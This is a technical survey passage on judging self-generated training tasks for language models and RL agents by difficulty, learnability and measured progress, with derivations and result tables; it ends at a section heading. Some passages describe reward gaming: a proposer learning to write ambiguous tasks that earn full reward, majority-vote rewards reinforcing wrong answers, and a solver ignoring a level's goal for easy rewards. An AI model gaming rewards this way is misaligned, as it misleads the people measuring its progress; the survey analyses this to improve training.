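# Measuring the Quality of Self-Generated Training Experience: Difficulty, Diversity and Learnability

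## What self-generated experience is and what its quality means

Self-generated experience consists of the tasks a learning system writes for its own training, its attempts at them, and the feedback on those attempts. The practice is older than language models. Earlier programs learned Go by playing against themselves, and the rules of the game determined the winner. Language models began producing their own experience through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned the reward. This method needs tasks and reliable checks, and people usually had to write both. AppWorld, which simulates everyday applications for training and testing AI agents, reports that data generation took five months of human effort.

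A model that writes its own tasks removes much of that cost. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write and solve coding tasks with no outside data, and the model's scores rose in both mathematics and code. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected 1,250 papers on systems that help improve themselves, by this and other means, and 74% of them appeared in 2026.

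But tasks that are easy to generate may be useless for training. A model can produce a million sums it already knows how to do, or a million riddles with no answer, and training on either wastes compute. Researchers therefore need a way to tell good experience from bad, but they do not agree on what "good" means.

### One round of the loop

In most of these systems, a *proposer* writes tasks and a *solver* attempts them. The goal is to improve the solver. Papers also call the proposer a challenger, conjecturer, questioner or teacher, and the solver a student or agent. In Absolute Zero, a single model plays both roles with the same weights. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) instead starts with two copies of one model and trains them separately.

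The steps of a round are easy to see in *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) because its agents work in simulated environments such as AppWorld. The proposer starts from some state of the applications, explores them for several turns, declares a candidate task, and then carries it out. Afterward, the proposer writes the final task description and the system saves a snapshot of the resulting state. The snapshot serves as the answer key, and the state it records is known to be reachable because the proposer has just reached it.

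The *gate* is the check that decides which tasks enter training. In Explorer-Zero, a task passes if the proposer submitted a description, no declared intermediate step repeats another, and every application or object in the description appears in what the proposer actually did. The system then resets the applications and gives the solver the description, but not the snapshot or the proposer's route to it. The solver makes several attempts. A *verifier*, the general name for whatever judges an attempt, compares each attempt's final state with the snapshot and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

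Both roles then train in alternating phases, with one staying fixed while the other learns. The solver's reward comes from the verifier. The proposer's reward peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, and the proposer earns bonuses for declaring intermediate steps and using a range of actions. After these updates, the loop starts again with a slightly different proposer and solver.

Other systems use the same structure with different components. In Absolute Zero, a Python interpreter serves as both gate and verifier. It runs each proposed program to check that it works, and its output determines whether the solver was right. Bailey and colleagues use Lean, a programming language whose compiler can check mathematical proofs. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) applies formal verification to Rust programs. Where no such tool exists, some systems treat the majority answer among the solver's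 own attempts as correct. This takes little compute, but nothing outside the model checks the answer.

The *solve rate* p of a task is the probability that the current solver succeeds at it. The system estimates p as the fraction of attempts that succeed, so 4 successes in n = 8 attempts give an estimate of 0.5. An estimate from eight attempts is imprecise. If the true p is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.18, and a task that the solver can do one time in ten will show no successes in 43% of groups of eight attempts. The solve rate also changes as the solver is trained, even though the task stays the same.

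### What a group of attempts teaches

An invented example will help. A small model attempts four tasks, eight times each.

Task A is a one-step sum that the solver always gets right. Task B is an olympiad problem that it never solves. Task C asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 6 or by 10 but not by both. The solver finds the correct answer, 200, in four of eight attempts. In the other four, it fails to subtract the multiples of 30 from both counts. Task D asks how many ways four friends can sit at a round table. The answer is 6 if rotations count as the same seating, or 24 if the chairs are numbered, and the wording fits both readings. The answer key lists 6, and the solver gives each answer four times.

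A widely used rule for turning these attempts into learning is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which compares the attempts at one task with each other. In the form that Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give in their survey, attempt i with reward rᵢ receives the *advantage*

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

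The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

| Task | Successes | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: easy | 8/8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none occur |
| B: out of reach | 0/8 | 0 | 0 | none occur | 0 |
| C: hard but sound | 4/8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
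| D: ambiguous | 4/8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |

For A, every reward equals the mean, so the numerators and the denominator are all zero, and by convention the software sets the advantage to zero. The same happens for B, where the rewards are all at the opposite extreme. Neither task changes the solver, apart from the effect of a separate penalty that many systems add to keep the model near its starting point. C and D do change it, because four attempts have positive advantages and four have negative ones. Between these cases, successes and failures have advantages of different sizes. With one success in eight attempts, the success has an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure has one of about −0.38.

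*Question Begets Question* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general case. If the solver succeeds at a task with probability p, the standard deviation within a group of attempts is √(p(1−p)), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is 0.5. Its square, p(1−p), is the *learnability score*. A group is useless if all G attempts succeed or all fail, which happens with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. For eight attempts, that is under 1% when p is 0.5 and about 92% when p is 0.01. Liu and colleagues show that as p shrinks, G has to grow roughly as 1/p to keep the chance of a useless group below a fixed level, so the tasks the solver most needs help with require many attempts.

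Useless groups are common in practice. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to turn word problems into optimisation programs, and ran the current solver eight times on every proposed problem with a verified answer. The solver failed all eight attempts on 55.7% of these problems, so it would have learned nothing from them under an all-or-nothing reward. It succeeded one to six times on 32.3%, and seven or eight times on the remaining 12.0%.

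If the verifier gives partial credit, eight failed attempts can still receive different rewards, and the solver can learn from them. Liu and colleagues reward the intermediate steps a failed attempt completed. The share of solver attempts with zero reward ended near 22%, compared with 39% without such credit. Which tasks the solver can learn from also depends on the update rule. Bailey and colleagues train their solver only on correct attempts at problems with a solve rate of one half or less. This excludes task A because its solve rate is too high and task B because it has no correct attempts.

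### The gain that counts

C and D have the same solve rate and the same eight advantages. Yet training on C strengthens a piece of reasoning that works on other counting problems, while training on D strengthens one reading of a vague sentence. Nothing in the counts separates them. The difference lies in what the solver can do afterwards, and that suggests a definition:

quality of experience = performance on the target tasks after training on it − performance on the same tasks after spending the same computing some other way.

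*Target tasks* are tasks outside the generated set on which somebody wants improvement. *CompassPlay* (2026) defines the utility of a single task as the fall in the solver's loss, a measure of error, on reference problems after one small hypothetical training step on that task.

The second half of the definition, the comparison, can turn a gain into a deficit. On AppWorld, Liu and colleagues' larger agent completed 25.15% of test tasks before training and 59.67% after self-play, a gain of 34.5 points. The strongest other self-play method they tried reached 51.93%, so the gain over that method is 7.7 points. Reinforcement learning on the human-written tasks reached 62.65%, about 3 points better than self-play. Somebody with no human-written tasks should care about the comparison with the other self-play method, and somebody with plenty of them about the comparison with training on human-written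 tasks. The gain over the agent's score before training isn't very useful to either.

Bailey and colleagues come closer to what the definition requires. They use a fixed set of 3,323 Lean theorem statements as targets, tune three reinforcement-learning baselines that train only on those statements, and measure compute by the number of attempts and tasks the models generate. Self-play reaches a ceiling 7% above that of reinforcement learning alone. Both ceilings are extrapolated from fitted curves, but refitting on half the data moved them by only about 1%, so the difference is probably real. It is much smaller than the total improvement over the untrained model, most of which reinforcement learning alone would have produced.

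Quality in this sense depends partly on the learner. Task A, for example, was presumably useful to an earlier version of the same solver. Bao and colleagues had a stronger model write variants of competition problems for a 7-billion-parameter solver. After training on 6,000 variants written without regard to its progress, the solver scored 14.5% on recent papers of the AIME, an American school competition. It scored 16.5% after training on the same amount of data written over 20 rounds, with each round fitted to what it could already mostly do. A teacher wrote these tasks, so they are not strictly self-generated, but quality depends on the learner in both cases.

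The quality of self-generated experience also depends on the target tasks. *CompassPlay* reruns Absolute Zero's coding set-up with and without training the proposer to write difficult but solvable tasks. Coding accuracy was 56.9% with the trained proposer and 55.0% when only the solver role was trained. On mathematics, the scores were 47.7% and 48.0%. The solver-only figures come from one run, so the small reversal means little, but training the proposer did not improve mathematics accuracy. Targets can also differ much more from the training tasks. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and Li, 2026) starts two models from random weights. One writes programs that output strings of bytes, and the other learns to predict the bytes. The paper then tests the predictor on natural data that neither model has seen.

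The quality of experience also depends on the training budget. Bailey and colleagues found that when they froze the proposer, the solver soon learned all it could from its tasks, so experience that looks good over a short run can look poor over a long one. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, show a similar curve for a solver that trains on its own answers. Its average on mathematics tests rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, and further rounds added little or did harm. They attribute this plateau or decline to errors accumulating in the answers, rather than to the solver having no more to learn from its tasks.

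Measuring quality directly means repeatedly training on the experience and testing the result. One method, SOAR, does this inside the loop by training a copy of the solver on each group of proposed tasks and rewarding the proposer based on the copy's improvement on reference problems. In *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation, each step of the proposer's training needed 16 of these inner runs, and 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours. The reward applied to each group as a whole, so it did not distinguish between tasks within a group.

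So people use proxies, mostly ones they can compute from attempts the solver has to make anyway. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues define the proposer's reward as the expected improvement from training on a task, but compute it as one minus the solve rate, or zero if the solver always or never solves the task. This formula depends only on how well the solver does now, so C and D both score 0.5.

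### What a score describes and what people do with it

Variety is a property of a set of tasks, so the solve rate of a single task can't measure it. Each of a hundred copies of C would look ideal, but the hundredth would teach the solver very little. Averages over a set can also mislead. A set made half of As and half of Bs has a mean solve rate of 0.5, the same as a set of Cs, but contains no signal, so it helps to see the whole distribution. Other measures make sense only over a whole run. Yang and colleagues recommend tracking the system's internal reward alongside its score on a frozen outside test, because the reward can keep rising after the score has stopped.

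A flaw in the score also matters more for some uses than for others. Jiang and colleagues use the solve rate to report on their experience (the percentages above), to filter it (they discard tasks at 0/8 and 8/8), and, in a comparison experiment, to reward the proposer, which trains it toward tasks with solve rates between 0.25 and 0.75. The harm grows in that order. If the solve rate doesn't distinguish C from D, a published table misleads its readers a little, and a filter lets some Ds into training. A proposer rewarded by the solve rate will learn to write Ds, which may well be easier to write than Cs and earn the same reward.

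The literature defines quality in five competing ways. The most common is difficulty matched to the learner, which favors tasks like C and D, which the solver sometimes gets right, over A and B. The second is how much the solver improves after training on the experience, whether measured directly or estimated. The third is the variety of the whole collection, since a good task loses its value when the proposer keeps writing it. The fourth, from information theory, is the amount of structure that this learner can extract and reuse with its limited computing, excluding noise such as the solver's switching between the two readings of D. The fifth is validity, which requires a task to be well posed and its answer correct, and would have ruled out D.

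## Quality as difficulty matched to the learner

Teachers try to set work that a pupil can almost do. Educational psychologists call this range of tasks the "zone of proximal development", and machine learning researchers can find it by counting how often the current solver succeeds. The case for judging experience this way is strong because the score takes little extra computation and adjusts as the solver improves. It also doesn't require knowing how hard a task is in itself, or how well a perfect solver would do on it. An earlier score, regret, did require knowing how well a perfect solver would do, and much of the argument for solve rates came from the problems this caused.

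### Regret and its estimates

PAIRED, a method that Dennis and colleagues published in 2020, trained a proposer to build levels for a solver. A level is one configuration of an environment, such as a maze with its walls and goal in particular places, so it plays the part of a task. The obvious way to get hard levels is to reward the proposer when the solver fails, but then the proposer can simply build mazes with no way out. PAIRED rewarded it for the solver's *regret*:

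regret on a level = return of the best possible policy on that level − return of the solver

On a maze with no way out, even the best policy fails, so regret is zero. Regret is also zero on a maze the solver has mastered. If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and the best policy always succeeds, regret is 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate.

Regret also brings a guarantee, described in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024). If the proposer and solver reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the solver's largest regret on any level is as small as any policy could make it. However, *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing ensures two neural networks will reach such an equilibrium.

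The practical difficulty is that outside small puzzles nobody knows what the best policy would achieve. The two most common substitutes rely on the solver's value function V, a network that predicts the return the solver will get from its current observation oₜ. *Positive value loss*, or PVL, is

PVL = (1/T) · Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) · δₖ , 0 ), where δₖ = rₖ + γV(oₖ₊₁) − V(oₖ)

Here δₖ is the surprise at step k: the reward received, plus the return predicted from the next observation, minus the return predicted one step earlier. The factor γ discounts later rewards, and λ controls how much later surprises count. PVL averages the positive totals over the T steps of an episode, so a level scores highly when the solver keeps doing better than V predicted. *Maximum Monte Carlo*, or MaxMC, is

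MaxMC = (1/T) · Σₜ ( R_max − V(oₜ) )

where R_max, the highest return the solver has ever obtained on the level, stands in for the return of the best policy.

Both estimates depend on how accurate V is. Suppose two mazes look the same to the solver, and V predicts 0.7 at every step in both. The solver always escapes the first maze but escapes the second only half the time. Its best return is 1 in each, so MaxMC is about 0.3 in each, although the true regrets are 0 and 0.5. In a maze the solver has never escaped, R_max is 0 and MaxMC is zero or less, even if the solver has much left to learn.

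Exact regret has a separate weakness, which Beukman and colleagues call *regret stagnation*. Their example uses two T-shaped mazes, one with the goal at the end of the left arm and the other with the goal at the end of the right arm. The solver can't see which maze it is in. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong arm, so a solver that guesses averages 0, while the best policy for each maze would get 1. The regret is 1 on both, and training can't reduce it. Ordinary mazes in the same collection give a reward of 0.9 for success and 0 for failure, so their regret is never above 0.9. A proposer that maximises regret will therefore propose the two T-mazes forever, and the solver may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

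Beukman and colleagues fix this with ReMiDi, an algorithm that works in rounds. Once the solver has minimised its worst regret, ReMiDi freezes the solver's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels already used, then starts a new regret game over the remaining levels. They prove that each round keeps the original guarantee and never worsens the largest regret among the levels still unused. But ReMiDi deals only with exact regret. Scores based on solve rates can have a similar problem, because a solver that guesses also has a solve rate of 0.5 on each T-maze.

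### Testing the estimates

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether PVL and MaxMC pick out useful levels. They built JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot with a laser range finder steers around obstacles to a goal, and took the best solver from one of the regret-based methods. They ran it on random levels and selected 2,500, spread evenly over ten bins by success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the solver on these levels again and compared each level's PVL and MaxMC scores with its success rate, p, and its learnability score, p(1−p).

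MaxMC showed no correlation with learnability and a slight one with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that levels the solver had already mastered often scored as highly as levels on its frontier. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the estimates correlate with success rate and not with regret. The authors suspect that the value function is at fault, because a robot that sees only nearby obstacles can't predict its return well.

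The effect on training was large. Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) generates random levels and stores the ones with high scores for reuse, and ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels. Rutherford and colleagues recorded what these methods had in storage, averaged over training:

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored by PLR with PVL | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
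| Stored by PLR with MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Stored by ACCEL with PVL | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Stored by ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Random levels, before selection by p(1−p) | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Selected by p(1−p) | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

Learnability, p(1−p), can be at most 0.25. Each method has its own solver, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. But the levels PLR and ACCEL stored were about as learnable as random ones, so scoring and storing levels achieved almost nothing by this measure.

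Their alternative, *Sampling for Learnability*, generates 5,000 random levels every 50 updates by default. It runs the current solver on them, computes p(1−p) for each and keeps the highest-scoring levels. Until the next selection, it trains the solver on a mixture of these and fresh random levels, or in JaxNav on the selected levels alone. The extra attempts add little time because the simulator can run thousands of levels in parallel and the program doesn't compute gradients for them. A single-robot training run took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 each for PLR and ACCEL.

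Rutherford and colleagues wanted to measure robustness, which an average over a few hand-made levels doesn't do. They sampled 10,000 random levels known to be solvable, ran each trained solver ten times on every level, and found the fraction α of levels on which that solver did worst. They then ran the solver again on those levels, so that bad luck in the first runs wouldn't distort the result, and reported its mean success. This measure, borrowed from finance, is called the *conditional value at risk*.

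With one robot, Sampling for Learnability beat PLR, ACCEL and training on random levels over a wide range of α. Averaged over all 10,000 levels, the methods performed about equally, so the gain came from the hard levels. Similarly, in Minigrid, a grid world of mazes, most methods did equally well on the standard hand-made test levels, but Sampling for Learnability did clearly better on the worst levels. It also did best with four robots and, given the same computing time as PLR, in XLand-Minigrid, where the rules change from task to task.

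Two further comparisons show that regret was a reasonable target but had been poorly estimated. Replacing MaxMC with p(1−p) in PLR and ACCEL improved both methods. Scoring levels as 1 − p after removing every unsolvable one, which is very close to using true regret, matched Sampling for Learnability with one robot. When unsolvable levels were left in, the same 1 − p score performed poorly because those levels received the highest scores. The learnability score, p(1−p), needs no such filter because an unsolvable level has p = 0 and scores zero.

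### Where p(1−p) comes from

The simplest derivation multiplies p, the chance that an attempt succeeds and so gives the solver something to reinforce, by 1 − p, the room left for improvement. The product is zero for a mastered task, where p is 1, and for a hopeless one, where p is 0. This argument is rough, but an experiment in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) shows that both factors matter. The experiment compared solvers trained on tasks chosen by the product, by p alone, by 1 − p alone, or at random. In a task where the solver must steer a point through a gate, the mean rewards after a million training steps were 0.84 for the product, 0.50 for p, 0.01 for 1 − p and 0.36 for random choice. In a small programming puzzle, they were 0.76, 0.11, 0.01 and 0.64, in the same order.

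Measuring p by running the solver on every candidate raised the total number of steps there from 1 million to 17 million for the gate task and 34 million for the puzzle. A version that used fewer steps by estimating p from the value function scored 0.71 on both. PLR, an existing method, scored 0.69 and 0.70 with the same number of steps as this version. The advantage over PLR had therefore nearly disappeared by the end of training, although the value-function version had learned faster on the gate task.

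A statistical derivation gives the same formula. A reward r that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has mean p, and since r² = r, its variance is p − p², which is p(1−p). The score therefore measures how inconsistent the solver is. It is also closely tied to the chance that a group of n attempts is mixed, and so not useless:

1 − pⁿ − (1−p)ⁿ

With n = 2 this comes to 2p(1−p), so the learnability score is half the chance that two attempts disagree. With n = 8, the chance that the attempts don't all agree is 0.99 at p = 0.5, 0.90 at p = 0.25 and 0.57 at p = 0.1. This chance changes much less around p = 0.5 than p(1−p) does, and p(1−p) falls to 36% of its maximum at p = 0.1. If all that matters is whether a group of eight contains a signal, a solve rate of 0.25 is nearly as good as 0.5.

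The third derivation, a theorem by Tzannetos and colleagues, concerns the expected improvement from one training step. In their setting, every task is one choice between two actions. The right action reaches the goal with probability p\*, and the wrong one never does. If the solver picks the right action with probability q, its solve rate is p = q·p\*. The solver stores a separate number for each action in each task, converts those numbers into probabilities with softmax, and learns by REINFORCE, a basic rule that makes rewarded actions more likely.

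The steps are then easy to follow. With probability 1 − p the attempt earns nothing and the numbers stay as they were. With probability p it succeeds, and REINFORCE raises the right action's number by η(1−q) and lowers the wrong action's by the same amount, where η is the learning rate. Both numbers move toward their ideal values, by 2η(1−q) in total. Multiplying this by the chance of success and replacing q with p/p\* gives

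expected improvement = 2η · p · (1 − p/p\*)

If a perfect solver's success rate, p\*, is 1, the improvement is 2η times the learnability score, p(1−p). If p\* is 0.5, the improvement is largest at p = 0.25 and falls to zero at p = 0.5, where the learnability score is highest. Because p\* is not known in advance, the authors set it to 1 for every task, and they acknowledge that this could lead to poor task choices when even a perfect solver is unlikely to succeed.

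The derivation rests on other assumptions that self-generated training rarely satisfies. It assumes that training on one task has no effect on any other, which excludes transfer to target tasks, the purpose of generating experience. It also defines improvement as movement of the stored numbers toward their ideal values, rather than as a rise in the solve rate. In this two-action case with p\* = 1, the rise in the solve rate from one small step is about 2ηp²(1−p)², which also peaks at p = 0.5 but falls faster, to 13% of its maximum at p = 0.1. Finally, the derivation covers only one step of training, so a task that is out of reach now but would lead to a new skill later gets no credit. The theorem is therefore good evidence only that the score has the right general shape for immediate learning on the task itself.

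### The same score in language-model training

Two papers in 2025 carried this argument over to language models, where a solver writes thousands of tokens before receiving one reward. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, began from the fact that when the learning rate is small, the gain in expected reward from one update is roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. They then showed, under an assumption about correlations between tokens, that

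squared length of the gradient ≤ S × p(1−p)

where S measures how strongly the solver's outputs respond to changes in its weights. For a question with a very high or very low solve rate, the right-hand side is small unless S is large, so one update can't achieve much. But this is an upper limit. It gives a good reason to drop questions at the extremes and a weaker one to favour those in the middle, because a question with p = 0.5 may still produce a small gradient.

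The limit also depends on the update rule. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes p(1−p) from the formula. The formula can still depend on p through S, which equals 2p(1−p) in the two-action example with p\* = 1. Foster and colleagues note that several attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, worked much better without this division. The limit applies in full when the division is left out.

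Their method samples four times as many questions as a training batch needs, attempts each one eight times and keeps those with the highest p(1−p). They tested it on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters with three update rules, PPO, VinePPO and GRPO:

| Update rule | Training questions | Test accuracy without → with selection | Reduction in steps to match the baseline's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH (competition problems) | 19.1% → 21.8% | 2.5 times |
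| PPO | GSM8K (school problems) | 51.1% → 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% → 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% → 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO | ORZ57K (mixed mathematics) | 35.5% → 37.1% | 1.5 times |

Counting steps somewhat overstates the method's speedup, because each step includes the extra sampling. A PPO step took 280 seconds with selection and 220 without, so training in 2.5 times fewer steps is about twice as fast. For VinePPO, which already makes hundreds of attempts per question, the overhead was under 3%.

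The gains are consistent but modest. In the GSM8K runs, accuracy on the training questions approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%, and selection did not change their ratio. The solver learned its training questions faster, but it did not generalize better. When Foster and colleagues applied the method to Oat-Zero-1.5B, which had already undergone heavy reinforcement learning, they still found plenty of high-scoring questions, but training on them barely helped. They also note that a question about the result of a coin flip would score very well.

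Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, took a different theoretical route. Many training methods penalise a solver for drifting from its starting point, with a coefficient β that sets the strength of the penalty. For each question there is then a best policy that balances reward against drift, and the authors ask how far the starting policy is from it. Their measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions, and its exact value is

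distance = ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

They claim that this distance to the best policy is always at least p(1−p)/(2β²), which would make questions with p = 0.5 the most valuable. The claim is not true in general, because at p = 0.5 and β = 1 the distance is 0.120 and the supposed minimum is 0.125. The expression is a good approximation only when β is large. Penalties as small as β = 0.1 are common in practice, and there the distance is 4.3 for p = 0.5 and 6.7 for p = 0.1, so it is larger for the harder question. Distance to the best policy also resembles regret more than it resembles the size of the next update.

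Their experiments don't depend on this inequality and are more convincing. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each, and discarded every problem whose solve rate fell outside a chosen band. They kept sampling until each batch was full, so every run trained on batches of the same size.

| Problems kept | Average over five mathematics tests |
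|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| 0 < p < 1 | 27.3 |
| 0.1 < p < 0.9 | 28.4 |
| 0.2 < p < 0.8 | 29.8 |
| 0.3 < p < 0.7 | 30.1 |
| 0.4 < p < 0.6 | 29.9 |

Removing the problems that give no signal raised the score by one point, and narrowing the band raised it by almost three more. So difficulty matters beyond whether a group is mixed, even under GRPO. Filters that removed only easy or only hard problems scored between 23.8 and 25.9, all below no filtering. One of them removed only problems that the solver never solved, and lost 1.4 points. Those problems produce no update anyway, so there is no obvious reason for removing them to do harm, and differences of a point or so may be chance. The gain from the 0.3–0.7 band is larger, and a 7-billion-parameter model also improved with that band, from 39.6 to 41.8.

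Bae and colleagues also tested whether the solve rate has to be measured on the current solver. Filters based on a single measurement before training, using either the starting model or a larger one, gave average scores between 26.3 and 28.4, compared with 29.8 when the same band was measured continually. The difference supports this view's central claim that a task's difficulty is relative to a learner at a particular moment. However, runs with narrow bands took longer overall, because the solver had to attempt many more problems to fill a batch with solve rates between 0.4 and 0.6.

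### Two rewards for a proposer

So far, the solve rate has served to select from tasks that already existed. In self-play the proposer writes the tasks, and the score becomes its reward. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, set out the rewards of several 2025 systems in common notation. Absolute Zero uses the 1 − p rule described earlier, with nothing for unsolved tasks. For R-Zero, a system in which one copy of a model writes questions for another, the proposer's reward is

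1 − 2·|p − 0.5| − a penalty for repeating questions

R-Zero uses a majority vote instead of an answer key, so p in this formula is the share of attempts that agree with the majority. The table shows both rewards for the four example tasks, with eight attempts at each and no repetition penalty. The regret column is based on the assumption that a perfect solver would always match the answer key.

| Task | Solve rate | Regret | p(1−p) | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
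|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: easy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: out of reach | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 if all eight answers differ, 1 if exactly four agree |
| C: hard but sound | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D: ambiguous | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

Task B's score depends heavily on where the reference answer comes from. Every attempt at the task is wrong, so any score based on a reliable answer key is zero. If the reference answer comes from majority voting, four matching wrong answers earn the proposer the full reward, and the solver would then learn to repeat the mistake.

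The two formulas also differ in the difficulty they encourage. For a task the solver gets right once in eight attempts, Absolute Zero's reward is 0.875 and R-Zero's is 0.25, if the vote happens to settle on the correct answer. For a task it gets right seven times in eight, the rewards are 0.125 and 0.25. Absolute Zero's formula is in effect regret with impossible tasks removed, where a task counts as possible if the solver succeeds at least once. R-Zero's formula peaks at the same point as p(1−p) but drops more steeply on either side. At p = 0.25 it is half its maximum, while p(1−p) is three quarters of its own.

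In practice, Absolute Zero's reward favors very hard tasks less than it seems to, because the solver will often fail all eight attempts at such a task, and the proposer then gets no reward. If p is the true solve rate, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest at p ≈ 0.26. The proposer therefore gains most on average from tasks the solver gets right about one time in four. This optimal solve rate would be lower if the solver made more attempts per task.

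There is little direct evidence on which formula is better. Rutherford and colleagues tried several scoring formulas in their navigation experiments, all of them zero at p = 0 and p = 1. A score that rose steadily as tasks got harder, like Absolute Zero's, did as well as p(1−p) with one robot but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid. A score that was equal for every task the solver sometimes solved did worse than p(1−p) but better than PLR and ACCEL. For language models, Yu, Liang and colleagues list averages over nine benchmarks of 53.7 for R-Zero and 52.8 for Absolute Zero, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which averaged 49.9. But R-Zero trains on questions checked by vote and Absolute Zero on code checked by execution, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward formula.

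Other systems use smoother reward functions. SPICE, another 2025 system, writes questions from a collection of documents and gives a valid question the reward exp(−(v − 0.25)²/0.02), where v is the variance of the solver's results. If each result is either right or wrong, the reward is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.82 at p = 0.25 and 0.37 at p = 0.125, so the proposer loses little reward when p is close to 0.5 but not exactly there.

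### Repairs and extensions

The original learnability score works only for tasks that the solver either passes or fails. Variance could extend it to any numerical reward, but Monette and colleagues found that in several environments, returns also varied widely on levels where the solver did very badly. Their *generalised learnability* multiplies the standard deviation of the returns on a level by a bell curve centred on the average return over all stored levels. A level then scores well only if its returns vary and their average is close to typical for the current solver. In Craftax, a large survival game with many kinds of reward, this score beat PLR with MaxMC.

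The same researchers give the best evidence that regret is still useful. Their method keeps a probability for each stored level and adjusts it by gradient steps, with an extra term that stops the probabilities from concentrating on a single level. They can prove that an idealised version of the procedure converges when it uses regret, but they can't prove this for learnability. In Minigrid, where a program can compute the exact regret, the version that used it was clearly the most robust on worst-case levels. In XLand-Minigrid, where only the PVL estimate was available, learnability did best. This fits what Rutherford and colleagues found with their own near-exact regret, and it suggests using regret where it can be computed and the solve rate elsewhere. For open-ended language tasks, that nearly always means the solve rate.

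*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses p(1−p) in *DiCode*, a system that generates whole environments. A language model writes Python programs that alter the world and rules of Craftax, and a separate solver trains in the resulting levels. To choose a starting point for a new level, the system looks for existing levels that the solver completes at least half the time and whose modified versions, if any, the solver completes less than a quarter of the time. It then samples among these in proportion to p(1−p). The aim is to find where the step from one level to the next was too large and add a level in between. The solver's average return was 17% higher than with the strongest alternative, and it sometimes won late-game fights that solvers trained with earlier methods never won.

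A low solve rate is evidence of difficulty only if the solver has a reason to attempt the task. Mitsides and colleagues ran into this problem in Craftax, which rewards the solver for simple things like eating and collecting wood. A solver placed in a level designed to teach combat could collect plenty of reward while ignoring the combat. Its solve rate was then low because it wasn't attempting the goal, and the language model received false feedback that the level was too hard. They fixed this by adding a bonus for completing the level's goal, set to at least twice the reward the solver currently gets in the ordinary game.

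Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, tried to improve the estimate of regret. They argue that PVL captures errors in the value function but misses errors in the solver's model of how the environment behaves. Their score therefore adds a second term, the average error of a network that predicts what the solver will observe next. In Minigrid mazes, a solver trained with their full method for 10,000 updates did as well as or better than solvers trained for 20,000 updates with ACCEL, PLR and two other methods. At equal numbers of updates, its mean solve rate was 22% higher than ACCEL's, and training took 6% more computing time.

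Part of that gain comes from also measuring how much training on one task helps with others, which a solve rate cannot show. Two equally hard tasks may differ greatly in how much they help. Cho and colleagues use vocabulary as an example. Learning Spanish words helps with English ones because the languages share many roots, while learning Japanese words helps much less. Their *co-learnability* score for a task is the average fall in the estimated difficulty of the tasks replayed in the following cycle. The measure is crude, since all the tasks trained in one cycle share the credit for that fall. But it is based on how performance changes after training, which p(1−p) is only meant to predict.

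## Quality as measured progress

On the second view, experience is good if the solver does better after training on it, and its difficulty, variety and correctness matter only through their effect on that improvement. A score that measures improvement could separate task C from task D, which the solve rate can't, but computing it usually requires training the solver first.

### From prediction error to learning progress

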